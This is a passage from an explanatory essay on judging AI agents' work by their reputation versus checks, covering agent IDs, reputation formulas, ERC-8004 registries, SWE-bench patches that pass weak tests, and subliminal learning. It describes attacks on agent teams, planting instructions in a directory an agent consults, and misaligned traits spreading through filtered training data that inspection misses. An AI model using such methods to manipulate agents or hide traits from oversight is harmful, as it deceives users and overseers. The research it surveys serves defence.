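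In Friedman and Resnick's model, a large population of players repeatedly meet in random pairs. Both players in a pair do well if both cooperate, but each can do better in that meeting by cheating. Players sometimes make mistakes, and they come and go. Anyone can take a new name at any time, and nobody can connect it to the old one. If everyone trusts newcomers, a player can cheat, change names and cheat again. Cooperation survives if newcomers have to accept poor treatment at first. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement in their model can produce significantly more cooperation than this one.

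Credit reports illustrate why the dues are necessary. Suppose an honest report earns its author €100, while a firm that invents its figures saves €60 on research and earns €160. Buyers discover the fabrication soon after paying and never deal with that name again.

- **The firm can't change its name.** Inventing a report gains it €60 and costs it every later sale at €100, so honesty pays if it expects even one more sale.
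- **New names are free and buyers trust newcomers.** The firm can invent every report under a fresh name and earn €160 each time.
- **New names are free, but buyers pay €80 less for the first report under any name.** A firm that invents every report now earns €100 − €80 + €60 = €80 each time, which is less than an established honest firm earns. Building up a good name and then cashing it in doesn't pay either, because the firm gains €60 and then loses €80 when it starts again.

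The discount has to exceed the €60 gain from cheating, and honest newcomers have to offer it too. This is the social cost in the paper's title. It also complicates the fairness argument for ignoring names. A new credit-data firm may struggle to win its first customers because of prejudice, or because buyers are wary of newcomers in a market where anyone can start again under a new name.

Friedman and Resnick considered two ways to spare newcomers from initial distrust. One is an entry fee. If every new name costs €80, buyers can trust newcomers from the first report, but a small firm that expects to earn less than €80 will stay out. The other is to give each person one free name that they can never replace. Encryption can keep the issuer from learning which name belongs to whom, so people could remain anonymous but still be tied to their record.

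The example assumes that buyers discover invented figures only after paying. If they could detect them beforehand, cheating would earn nothing and the seller's identity would hardly matter. If they never detected them, cheating wouldn't hurt the seller's reputation. The incentive argument therefore applies to work that buyers can't easily check on delivery but later find faults in, such as many forecasts and supplier reports.

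The argument is weaker for AI agents in other ways. A person has to live with the consequences of losing a good name, but an instance that ends after one report has no later sales to lose. A record also doesn't constrain anyone who can open a new session. *IDs for AI Systems* proposes that a reloaded session keep its old ID to prevent such fresh starts. If a user goes back and takes a conversation in a different direction, the new branch would get its own ID, linked to the original. But a user can break the link by pasting the old conversation into a new session. Catching this might require comparing what each user types across sessions, which the paper describes as suitable only where the stakes are high.

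An operator can also copy an agent and present the copies as a thousand unrelated agents. People already do something similar with ordinary accounts. Chan and colleagues mention a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and creating fake accounts to stream it. Agents that all vouch for one another could likewise belong to one operator, which would make their endorsements worthless.

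The usual reply is that the incentive should fall on the operator. AI agents are not legal persons, as Chan and colleagues point out, but the people and companies behind them are. The credit-data firm loses contracts when its agents invent figures, whether or not the agents care. It can also address the problem, for example by rewriting the prompt, changing the model or checking reports before they go out. The same incentive might discourage people from lending their agent's ID to strangers, who could do lasting damage to its reputation.

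Much of the argument survives with this reply, but the incentive works only if an instance's ID leads to an operator that can't easily disappear. A large company with a public reputation is such an operator, but a person who runs a downloaded model on a home computer may not be, and a fraudster can register a new company after each scandal. Linking agents to a passport or bank account makes it harder to start over, though only where recipients insist on it. Scale can also weaken the incentive for honest operators, since a firm whose agents send three million reports a year may care little about one bad report to one manufacturer.

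Friedman and Resnick proved their result for idealised players who understand the game and pursue their own interests. The result shows that free name changes can undermine cooperation, but not how much agents' work would improve if their operators had to use lasting names.

### Privacy, targeting and unproven schemes

The researchers who proposed these measures also describe serious drawbacks. Even if an ID omits the user's name, the times and details of the agent's activity may be enough to identify the user. If the company that runs the agent keeps a list matching IDs to accounts, someone could steal it or a government could demand it. Linking agents to legal identities makes anonymity harder to keep, which could expose people to harassment and deter whistleblowers. Chan and colleagues conclude that identity binding won't suit every use of agents.

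IDs can also help attackers choose targets. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent uses the same ID everywhere, and a log of its activity leaks. An attacker could see that it regularly places €40,000 orders and always consults the same supplier directory. The attacker would then have reason to plant instructions in that directory rather than at random. Advertisers and political campaigns might also use long-lived IDs to learn about agents' users and influence them, much as cookies let companies follow people across websites.

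A forged or stolen ID can direct blame at an innocent person, who may lack the expertise to show that the system failed. *IDs for AI Systems* therefore recommends that investigators never treat an ID as conclusive. A genuine ID can also carry wrong information. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 but had not updated its system card since the first release. Anyone who followed an ID to that card would have read about an older model.

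Given these risks, *IDs for AI Systems* calls only for limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people. Under its proposal, agents without IDs could still use services, perhaps with a cap on their requests. This is far more lenient than United's ban and gives some access to newcomers and people who need privacy.

IDs also need wide adoption, because an ID is useful only if the recipient can recognise it. Secure web connections faced a similar problem and became normal without central enforcement, partly because browsers began to warn people about sites that lacked them. Agent IDs might spread the same way if large companies or popular software start to favour agents that have them.

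In the *International AI Safety Report* (November 2025), Bengio, Clare and colleagues reviewed proposals for verifiable agent identities, IDs for individual instances and auditable records of what users allow their agents to do. They judged it too early to tell whether any would be effective or practical at scale. Costs, compatibility with existing systems and resistance to tampering were still open problems.

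## The case for combining a source's record with a check on its work

To judge a credit report by its source, the purchasing agent needs to know how earlier reports from that source turned out. A name alone is no evidence of a report's quality, even if it is permanent and nobody can forge it. People who favour combining a source's record with a check therefore see identity mainly as a way for a downstream system to link past results to a source. The record gives a starting estimate of how likely the next report is to be good, and the check raises or lowers it.

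### Turning a record into a number

A common formula for the starting estimate is:

reliability = (good results + 1) / (all results + 2)

An agent with 17 good results out of 18 scores 18/20, or 0.9. A newcomer with no results scores 1/2, or 0.5. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, built a rating system for online markets around this estimate. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) still gives it as an example of calculating trust from past dealings.

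The added 1 and 2 represent what a buyer believes before seeing any results. As *Trust beyond reputation* (2011) explains, the buyer starts by treating every success rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely, then shifts toward higher rates after each good result and lower rates after each bad one. These updated beliefs form a curve called a beta distribution, and the formula gives its average. The additions keep tiny records from counting for too much, so an agent with one good result out of one scores 0.67 rather than 1. They matter less as results accumulate. With 170 good results out of 180, the estimate is 0.94, almost exactly the raw success rate.

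The same score can rest on very different amounts of evidence. An agent with 50 good results and 50 bad ones scores 0.5, just like a newcomer. One more good result would lift the newcomer to 0.67 but hardly move the other agent. *Explaining reputation assessments* (2020) describes TRAVOS, a trust system that accounts for this by also calculating a confidence level, based on how much of the beta distribution lies close to the estimate.

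Old results can mislead when an agent changes. Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies all earlier results each time a new one arrives. The credit-data firm sent 300 accurate reports before it moved to a cheaper model. If the new model gets its first ten reports wrong, the plain formula still gives the firm a score of 0.96, while a forgetting factor of 0.9 lowers it to 0.37. But with that factor the system never accumulates much evidence, so even an agent that has never made a mistake can't score above 0.92.

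A good record can also be part of a fraud. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned partly through honest sales and partly by rating each other. One precaution is to give more weight to results from large transactions, so that a seller can't build a reputation on trivial ones.

*Trust beyond reputation* applies the same estimate to groups as well as individuals, so a newcomer can start with a score based on similar agents instead of 0.5. For example, if agents with a similar configuration had produced 80 good reports out of 100, the purchasing agent could start a new one at about 0.79. This helps newcomers that resemble reliable agents, but it penalises good newcomers that resemble unreliable agents.

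### Adding the result of a check

Suppose the purchasing agent has a check that passes 95% of good reports and 50% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 reports from the agent with a score of 0.9, about 900 should be good, and 855 of those pass. So do 50 of the 100 bad reports. Of the 905 reports that pass, 94% are good.

A newcomer with a score of 0.5 would send 500 good reports and 500 bad ones. The check would pass 475 of the good ones and 250 of the bad ones, so only 66% of the reports that passed would be good.

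Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general formula:

chance that passed work is good = (r × g) / (r × g + (1 − r) × f)

Here r is the source's reliability, g is the share of good work that passes and f is the false-pass rate. The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate how the record and the check interact.

| What the purchasing agent knows | Agent with 17 good results in 18 | Newcomer |
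|---|---|---|
| The record only | 90% | 50% |
| The report passed a check with a 50% false-pass rate | 94% | 66% |
| The report passed a check with a 1% false-pass rate | 99.9% | 99.0% |

With the weak check, the established agent's report is far more likely to be good. With the strict check, the difference almost disappears.

The calculation so far assumes that bad reports from both agents are equally likely to pass the check. A newcomer that knows how the check works might tailor its bad reports to pass. If 90% of them did, a passed report from the newcomer would have only a 51% chance of being good, and the check would be almost useless. An established agent could do the same, but because of its better record, a passed report from it would still have about a 90% chance of being good. The purchasing agent therefore needs to know how often the check passes bad reports from this particular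 source, including deliberately bad ones. A false-pass rate measured only on honest mistakes could be far too low.

The record also helps with reports that fail. Under the weak check, 45 of the established agent's good reports would fail along with 50 bad ones, so a rejected report would still have a 47% chance of being good, compared with 9% for the newcomer. If the purchasing agent can take a second look at only some rejected reports, it should start with the established agent's.

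Counting every pass as a good result makes an agent's record look better than it should. An agent whose reports are good half the time would pass the weak check 72.5% of the time, so its score would drift towards 0.73 instead of 0.5. The purchasing agent can correct for this if it knows the check's error rates. Otherwise it should wait for better evidence, such as whether the bearings arrive on time.

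### Where the other two positions fit

The other two positions on quality are extreme cases of this formula. If the false-pass rate is zero, the last term in the denominator disappears, and work that passes the check is 100% likely to be good for any source that ever does good work. This is the calculation behind Yudkowsky's claim that a good enough argument screens off the speaker's authority. A correct proof checker comes close to this case, at least once people have agreed on what the theorem should state.

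If bad work passes as often as good work, the check cancels out of the formula and leaves only the source's reliability. The purchasing agent is in this position when it can't evaluate a forecast. If anyone can swap names freely, so that every name predicts the same reliability, the record drops out instead, and only the check can distinguish one report from another.

The formula covers the quality of work but not permission, such as whether Sarah authorised a flight booking.

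For questions of quality, much of the disagreement between the three positions is about four quantities. The false-pass rate matters most in the example above, since cutting it from 50% to 1% raises confidence in the newcomer's report more than the established agent's whole record would. People who picture machine-checked proofs will care less about who produced the work than people who picture credit reports.

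A strict check may cost more than the order is worth. A good record can then justify a cheaper check or none at all.

The parties also disagree about how reliable names are. If someone bought the established agent's name yesterday, the 17 good results under that name may have no bearing on today's report. The purchasing agent would believe a report that passed the weak check was 94% likely to be good, when the right figure might be 66%. With the strict check, the same mistake would make the estimate wrong by less than one percentage point.

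Finally, a downstream system must be able to use both kinds of evidence. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* that trust scores raised the rate of agreement in negotiations between language models by up to 23 percentage points, but only when the agents got explicit guidance on using them.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Building a source's record requires knowing which of its past answers were right, and often nobody knows. When several sources answer the same questions, statisticians can estimate each source's accuracy without knowing the right answers.

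Suppose three firms' agents each classify the same 1,000 suppliers as safe or risky. Agents A and B agree on 82% of them, while C agrees with each of the others on 66%. The purchasing agent can work out how accurate the three agents are from these figures, without knowing which suppliers are safe, if the agents make mistakes independently, each is right more often than not, and each is equally accurate on safe and risky suppliers. The only accuracies that fit are 90% for A and B and 70% for C. A and B would both be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, which gives 82% agreement. A and C would both be right 63% of the time and both wrong 3% of the time, which gives 66%, and the same is true of B and C.

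Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a more general method for medical records, where doctors may disagree about a patient and the true answer is unavailable. Their method allows more than two possible answers, and it estimates a table of error rates for each source. The table covers every kind of mistake separately, such as how often a doctor rates a sick patient as healthy. The method works roughly as follows:

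1. Make a first guess at the right answers, for example by taking the most common answer to each question.
2. Estimate each source's error rates by comparing its answers with those guesses.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate how likely each possible answer is, so that sources that seem more accurate count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Dawid and Skene tried this on data from anaesthetists who had rated the health of 45 patients on a four-point scale before surgery. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) reanalysed the data in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* with a modern version of the model, which left almost no doubt about the correct rating for 40 patients. They also applied it to five dentists who had looked for cavities in X-rays. Four were very good at recognising healthy teeth but worse at spotting cavities, while the fifth was much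 better at spotting cavities.

The separate error rates help in judging checkers. If a reviewing agent can only pass or fail a report, its table contains its false-pass rate and the share of good reports it passes, the two facts about a check that Bayes' rule requires. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests the method for cases where language models of differing reliability label the same material.

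Once the purchasing agent has estimated each source's accuracy, it can weight their votes. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) notes that the best weight for an independent source is the logarithm of its odds of being right. On a yes-or-no question, a source that is right 90% of the time counts about 2.6 times as much as one that is right 70% of the time, so it should outvote two of the less accurate sources but not three.

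All of this depends on the sources making mistakes independently, which AI agents often don't do. In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, Berti-Equille (2026) gave 160 multiple-choice exam questions to 13 agents built on five language models. The six agents that used Llama 3.2 were right 43–49% of the time, and the four that used Qwen 2.5 were right 76–83% of the time.

Dawid and Skene's method reached 50% accuracy, compared with 62% for a simple majority vote, and ranked the agents roughly in reverse order of quality. The Llama agents tended to make the same mistakes, and the method treated their agreement as a sign of accuracy. Its answers matched the Llama agents' most common answer on 98.8% of the questions, although that answer was right only 47% of the time. On simulated agents that made mistakes independently, the same code reached 99.2%, slightly better than a majority vote,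 so the poor result came from the shared mistakes rather than a fault in the program.

Berti-Equille then counted all the agents built on one model together as about one vote, and accuracy rose to 72%. On a larger set of 10,000 questions the gain was smaller, from 67% for a majority vote to 71%. The purchasing agent needs to know which model is behind each report because ten reports from the same model may contain little more evidence than one, whatever the model's reputation.

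Counting them as one vote usually made the results on these exam questions worse when the largest group was also the most accurate. Berti-Equille found no way to tell when that was the case without knowing some of the right answers.

Knowing a few of the correct answers helped a great deal. When Berti-Equille used 20 questions with known answers to choose the best single agent, that agent got 81% of the exam questions right. On three of the four question sets, this approach beat every method of combining answers that she tested. The agents used models small enough to run on a personal computer, and larger ones might share fewer mistakes. Still, the result suggests that the purchasing agent would do well to verify 20 reports thoroughly, even at some expense, and use them to choose which source to rely on.

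### ERC-8004's three registries

The Ethereum protocol ERC-8004 keeps names, records and checks in separate public registries. In *ERC-8004* (2025), De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis proposed that agents demand stronger evidence when more is at stake.

- **Identity:** Each agent gets a numbered token that points to a file describing the agent and how to contact it.
- **Reputation:** Clients post scores for an agent. They can add tags for what the score measures and link to further details, such as proof that they paid for the work.
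- **Validation:** An agent can ask a named validator to check a particular piece of work, and the validator replies with a score from 0 to 100. The validator might rerun the task, having put up money that it loses if it lies, or check a cryptographic proof that a certain model produced the output.

A purchasing agent could rely on reputation for a €200 order and ask for validation before spending €40,000. The ERC-8004 protocol doesn't specify how to combine the scores. Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, explains that the protocol deliberately leaves interpretation to whoever reads the scores, because early critics feared that a single official score would invite manipulation.

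The identity and reputation registries have run on Ethereum since January 2026, but as of September the official deployment did not include the validation registry, the part that checks the work. According to Singh, who writes for a company that sells blockchain services, the developers withdrew it for rework. Users who want validation have to arrange it with separate providers.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Only 3–15% of the registered agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file that listed at least one service. The ratings are also hard to compare, because clients use the score field for different things, including star ratings, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. Even scores with the same tag can mean different things. Under "review", some clients appear to have rated agents out of 5 and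 others out of 100.

A plain average of such scores is easy to manipulate because the deployed version puts almost no limit on the size of a score. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. The beta formula would prevent this because one bad result adds only one to the count. If all 1,552 ratings had been good, a bad one would lower the agent's score by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

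But the beta formula wouldn't stop people from inventing good results. Posting a rating typically costs about 0.25 to 5.5 cents, depending on the blockchain. An earlier version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification required an agent to authorise each reviewer in advance and acknowledged that this would only partly prevent spam. The deployed version lets anyone rate an agent except its owner and operators. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* flagged 59–91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as probable fronts for coordinated rating.

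The specification does warn against averaging everyone's ratings, and it is designed for users to select reviewers they trust. For example, a purchasing agent could count only reviews with proof of payment. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* similarly argues that the technology as a whole is meant to make specific claims auditable rather than to remove the need for trust. A payment receipt shows that a transaction took place, but the purchasing agent still has to decide whether to believe the client's opinion of the work.

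### Attention-based trust management

*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for teams of agents that combines a check on each message with a record for each agent. The check scores messages for six kinds of fault: factual errors, faulty logic, irrelevance, bias, lack of clarity and poor writing.

The scores are computed from a language model's *attention heads*, components that control how strongly the model draws on each part of a text. He and colleagues noticed that different faults produced different patterns of attention. They assembled more than 20,000 messages, with no more than one of the six faults in each, and trained a simple statistical model to recognise each fault from its attention pattern. If any score exceeds a set threshold, the system blocks the message. When the system can't settle a factual claim, it sends the claim to another language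 model that can search the web.

The system also stores each agent's scores. If it flags more than 80% of an agent's messages over the last 20 tasks, it removes the agent from the team.

He and colleagues tested this on small teams that answered questions, solved mathematics problems and wrote code while under attack. The check flagged 77–90% of the malicious messages, but also 7–10% of the messages on tasks that the team solved correctly. A language model simply asked to rate the messages flagged only 50–68% of the malicious ones.

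The benefit of adding agent records depended on the attack. The following results are for physics questions, with four agents passing messages along a chain.

| Attack | Success with no defence | With message checks | With agent records as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting messages in transit | 92.5% | 14.1% | 2.5% |
| Altering an agent's instructions | 69.3% | 51.4% | 49.6% |
| Inserting errors into an agent's output | 62.6% | 47.1% | 48.1% |
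| Spreading misleading messages | 67.7% | 46.4% | 46.3% |

The records made a clear difference only against the attack that rewrote messages. The last three rows look worse than they are because the team got 43.8% of the questions wrong even with the message checks in place and no attack. The checks had already prevented most of the extra errors these attacks would have caused, which left little for the records to improve.

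The records identified every malicious agent in these tests and misidentified no innocent ones. However, the attackers were persistent, and the 80% rule works well against that kind of attacker. At the detection rates above, an agent that sent malicious messages only half the time would have a little under half its messages flagged, so it would stay on the team. The records also contain only the check's verdicts, so an attacker that learns to write messages that pass the check will have a clean record too. In ERC-8004's design, by contrast, ratings from genuine clients could reveal faults that a validator missed.

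### Records from other kinds of work

A record can be accurate and still mislead if it comes from a different task. In Berti-Equille's results, an agent built on Google's small Gemma 2 model got 61% of the exam questions right, while a Llama agent instructed to be sceptical got 43%. But the Llama agent led by 58% to 44% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to tempt people into common misconceptions. The two tied on a set of school science questions. Anyone who used the exam scores to choose an agent for TruthfulQA would have picked the worse one. There were only 100 TruthfulQA questions, so the exact gap is uncertain.

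Some of the ranking carried over between sets of questions. The largest Qwen agent came first on all four, so its record on one would have been a good reason to choose it for the others. But all four sets were multiple-choice, which probably made the records more transferable than they would be between, say, writing code and negotiating a contract.

The obvious response is to keep a separate record for each kind of work. TRAVOS does this, and ERC-8004's tags would allow it if people used them consistently. Suppose the agent with 17 good results in 18 had reported on three subjects:

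| Subject | Good results | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | 12 out of 12 | 0.93 |
| Deliveries | 5 out of 5 | 0.86 |
| Stock levels | 0 out of 1 | 0.33 |
| All work | 17 out of 18 | 0.90 |

The overall score hides a possible weakness on stock levels. But the separate score for stock is based on a single report and leaves out 17 good results that may show the agent is generally careful. Dividing the record more finely would make each score more relevant but less certain.

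A compromise is to count results from other subjects but give them less weight than results from the same subject. Statistical software often builds in such assumptions. The program by Pullin and colleagues, for instance, starts by treating each rater roughly as if it had already rated eight items in each category and got 60% of them right. The purchasing agent could similarly treat the 17 good results on accounts and deliveries as two results on stock levels with a 95% success rate. After the one bad stock report, the agent's score for stock would be 0.63.

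The choice of two results is a judgement, and a different number would give a different score. The score matters more when the check is weak. If the next stock report passes the weak check from the earlier example, the purchasing agent should think it 77% likely to be good, rather than the 94% calculated from the overall score. If it passes the strict check, the corresponding figures are 99.4% and 99.9%.

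## What output checks miss

The 50% false-pass rate in the purchasing agent's example was invented, but researchers have measured something close to it for software by counting how much of the AI-written code that had passed its tests was bad. Others have studied text that AI systems write to train other models, where a fault can be almost impossible to see in the text itself.

### Patches that pass their tests

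Most of the evidence on code comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in open-source Python projects. An agent gets the project's code and a description of the problem, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The benchmark then runs tests that the project's developers wrote when they fixed the same problem.

The developers wrote those tests to confirm their own fix, so the tests can miss mistakes the developers never made. In one problem, the web framework Django had to pass a database password to another program as text. The developers' fix converted the password to text first, but their test only tried a password that was already text. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that 25 AI-written patches left out the conversion and still passed the test. Those patches would fail on a password stored as a number.

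*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) re-examined 877 passing patches from three coding tools. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed for the fix. The researchers first ran each project's full set of tests, and on average 7.8% of the patches failed.

Wang and his co-authors then had a language model write tests that would make an AI patch behave differently from the developers' patch, and the model succeeded for 29.6% of the patches. Different behaviour isn't always wrong. They inspected 77 of these patches by hand and found that 22 were certainly wrong and 4 were right, but they couldn't decide about the other 51. One of the wrong patches was for a mathematics library that, under a certain setting, rejected ordinary points because it wrongly treated their coordinates as imaginary. The patch stopped the library from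 checking coordinates at all under that setting, so points with imaginary coordinates got through. They estimate that 11% of all the passing patches were wrong, not counting the undecided ones.

*UTBoost* (2025) also added tests and found 169 wrongly passed patches in SWE-bench Verified, plus 176 in a related benchmark. Yu and colleagues had a language model write subtly flawed versions of the developers' fixes that still passed, and then write new tests to catch the flaws. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents, or about 20%. Before counting, the team inspected the tests for all 500 problems and corrected those for 53 problems that were too strict because they required details specific to the developers' fix. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

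A patch can also work and still be unfit to use. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 patches by five AI models without being told who wrote them. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing patches. That figure is adjusted for their strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had merged. Some of the AI patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. The agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback.

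These studies used agents from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may be different for current ones.

### Would the agent's name have helped?

The false-pass rate is the share of bad patches that passed the tests. It is higher than the figures so far, which are shares of passing patches that were bad, because most of these agents' patches were good. TRAE, the top-ranked agent, passed the original tests on 394 of the 500 problems, but 83 of those patches failed the stronger tests. If the 106 patches that failed the original tests were bad too, then 83 of TRAE's 189 bad patches had passed, or 44%, which is close to the invented 50%.

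The first two columns of figures below come from Yu and colleagues, and the same calculation gives the other two.

| Agent | Passed original tests | Also passed stronger tests | Share of passing patches that were bad | Estimated false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE | 78.8% | 62.2% | 21% | 44% |
| live-SWE-agent | 77.4% | 65.4% | 16% | 35% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 20% | 40% |
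| EPAM AI/Run | 76.8% | 63.8% | 17% | 36% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8% | 19% | 38% |

Knowing which of these agents wrote a passing patch would have helped only a little, because the chance that the patch was bad ranged only from 16% to 21% across agents. Choosing an agent by its past passes would even have favoured the wrong one, since TRAE had the most passes but fell to fifth place under the stronger tests. The three tools that Wang and colleagues studied differed even less, with 7.2% to 8.4% of their passing patches failing the full set of tests.

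But these comparisons are mostly between strong agents, and knowing an agent's name would probably help more if some were poor. Across all 30 agents, the rankings under the original and stronger tests had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean the same order, so the record of passes was still a rough guide.

An agent's name may be more useful for predicting faults that tests don't measure. METR found that GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality. A maintainer who knew this could check the style of the next GPT-5 patch first. Predicting faults this way requires a record of maintainers' decisions, because test results would not show the difference.

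The Django mistake appeared in 25 patches, so comparing several agents' patches would not have exposed it. Like the Llama agents that gave the same wrong exam answers, coding agents can agree because they have the same weakness.

Better tests caught far more bad patches than knowing which agent wrote them could have. Anyone who receives a patch can run the project's full set of tests. But the stronger methods in these studies compared each patch with the developers' own fix, or used that fix to write new tests. An unsolved problem has no such fix. In that case, the agent's record on similar problems is useful, especially if it shows how well earlier patches worked after people started using them.

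Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that developers' tests may be too strict because they were written to check one specific change. In a small sample METR reviewed, the tests had rejected a valid patch on 1 of 27 problems.

### Subliminal learning

A sufficiently careful reader could, in principle, find the fault in a bad patch. With training data, careful reading may not be enough. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, showed that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output has nothing to do with the trait. The main experiment had five steps:

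1. The researchers took a language model and instructed it to love owls. This was the *teacher*.
2. The teacher wrote lists of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384".
3. A filter removed anything that was not a list of numbers in the required format.
4. The researchers took a fresh copy of the original model, the *student*, and fine-tuned it on the lists, meaning that they trained it further. The student never saw the instruction about owls.
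5. They asked the student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

The student often said "owl". In the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026).

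Harmful traits spread in the same way. The researchers used a *misaligned* teacher, which tended to give harmful answers, and removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on what remained still began to give harmful answers. Live Science used one of these answers as the title of an article, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*.

Cloud and colleagues got a similar result with worked solutions to mathematics problems. They kept only solutions that reached the right answer and showed no sign of misalignment, but the student still became misaligned. The added check for correctness makes this a harder case for anyone who wants to judge outputs alone.

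The researchers also looked for the traits in the data by asking language models to classify it, putting examples in a model's prompt, and reading many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the traits.

The best predictor of whether a trait would spread was whether the teacher and student shared a *base model*, the model the researchers started from when making each one. Number lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students with the same base model but not students based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o affected each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version. A recipient would therefore need to know the other model's ancestry and its own, as well as the other model's product name.

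Cloud and his co-authors proved a theorem that helps explain this. In a simplified version of the argument, the student has *weights* (the numbers that training adjusts) w, and the teacher has weights w + d, where d is the small change that gave the teacher the trait. On any input, their outputs differ by about Jd, where J is the matrix of how much each output changes when each weight changes. One small step of training the student to copy the teacher's output moves the student's weights by a small multiple of JᵀJd. The overlap between that movement and d is proportional to |Jd|², which is never negative. Copying the teacher on any subject, including numbers, therefore never moves the student away from the trait and usually moves it closer. If the student starts from different weights, its J is also different, and the guarantee no longer holds.

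The theorem covers a single, very small training step. Real training takes many steps, so the theorem helps explain the owl result but doesn't predict how strong the effect will be.

### Paraphrases that contradict the trait

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) used ordinary sentences instead of lists of random numbers, which few people train a model on. The researchers told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. The researchers then fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 examples and compared it with a student trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no favourite animal.

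The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points and its preference for eagles by 11.1. Its preferences for wolves and elephants rose by only two or three points, and the change for owls was not statistically significant. In the earlier experiment with number lists, the preference for owls had risen by 48 points.

The researchers next gave the dolphin-loving teacher insults to paraphrase, such as "A dolphin's bloated appearance is aesthetically displeasing." The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. Eagles gained 12.8 points in the same test. The neutral teacher's paraphrases of the insults had no significant effect, so reading a lot about dolphins didn't by itself cause the rise.

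Gisler and colleagues used only one small model, and only two of the five animals showed a strong effect. They relied mainly on language models to judge whether the paraphrases were faithful, and they concede that slight differences in meaning may have survived.

They conclude that inspecting content cannot detect this kind of transmission. That may be too strong, because specialised tools sometimes work where ordinary reading and filtering fail. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work that recovered a teacher's trait from the training data by optimising a prompt. The paper's own method identifies the trait from the changes that fine-tuning made to the student's weights. But *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tried to find and remove the most influential parts of the training data, and its subtitle gives the result as "Not Reliably".

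### The dispute over LoRA

Many people fine-tune models with *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which saves computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. The add-on's capacity depends on a number called its *rank*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that LoRA caused the effect. In the paper's experiments, traits spread best at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and weakly at very low or high ones. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights.

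The effect also depended on the prompt. They trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with a standard opening instruction that identified the model as Qwen. With that instruction in place, the student at one rank named wolves 50% of the time. Without it, the rate was 13%, close to the 9% before training.

Two later papers show that traits can spread without LoRA. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, point out that Nief's team used the same learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, for every rank, and that it was far too small for the lowest ranks. When Feng's team tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks spread traits most strongly. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student trained with rank 1 named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% under full fine-tuning. With 500,000 lists,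 full fine-tuning also spread the preference strongly. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found subliminal learning under full fine-tuning too, in a much smaller model.

LoRA therefore seems to amplify the effect rather than create it. That still matters because many commercial fine-tuning services use LoRA. The finding about prompts also holds, because Feng and colleagues tested their student models with the same default prompt they had used in training. A company that gives its trained model a different prompt might see much less of the teacher's trait.

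Tang and colleagues also qualified the finding about base models. For number lists, a shared base model makes a very large difference but is not strictly necessary. When teacher and student came from the same small model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any student in the comparison group, and the typical rise was 35 percentage points. When the two models had started from different weights and seen their original training data in a different order, only 19% of students did, and the typical rise was 0.8 points, though a few students rose by much more.

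It matters less for some other kinds of training data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can spread between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions. Inspection is more likely to work in that case, since Feng and colleagues report that people and language models can often find subtle traces of the preference in the text.

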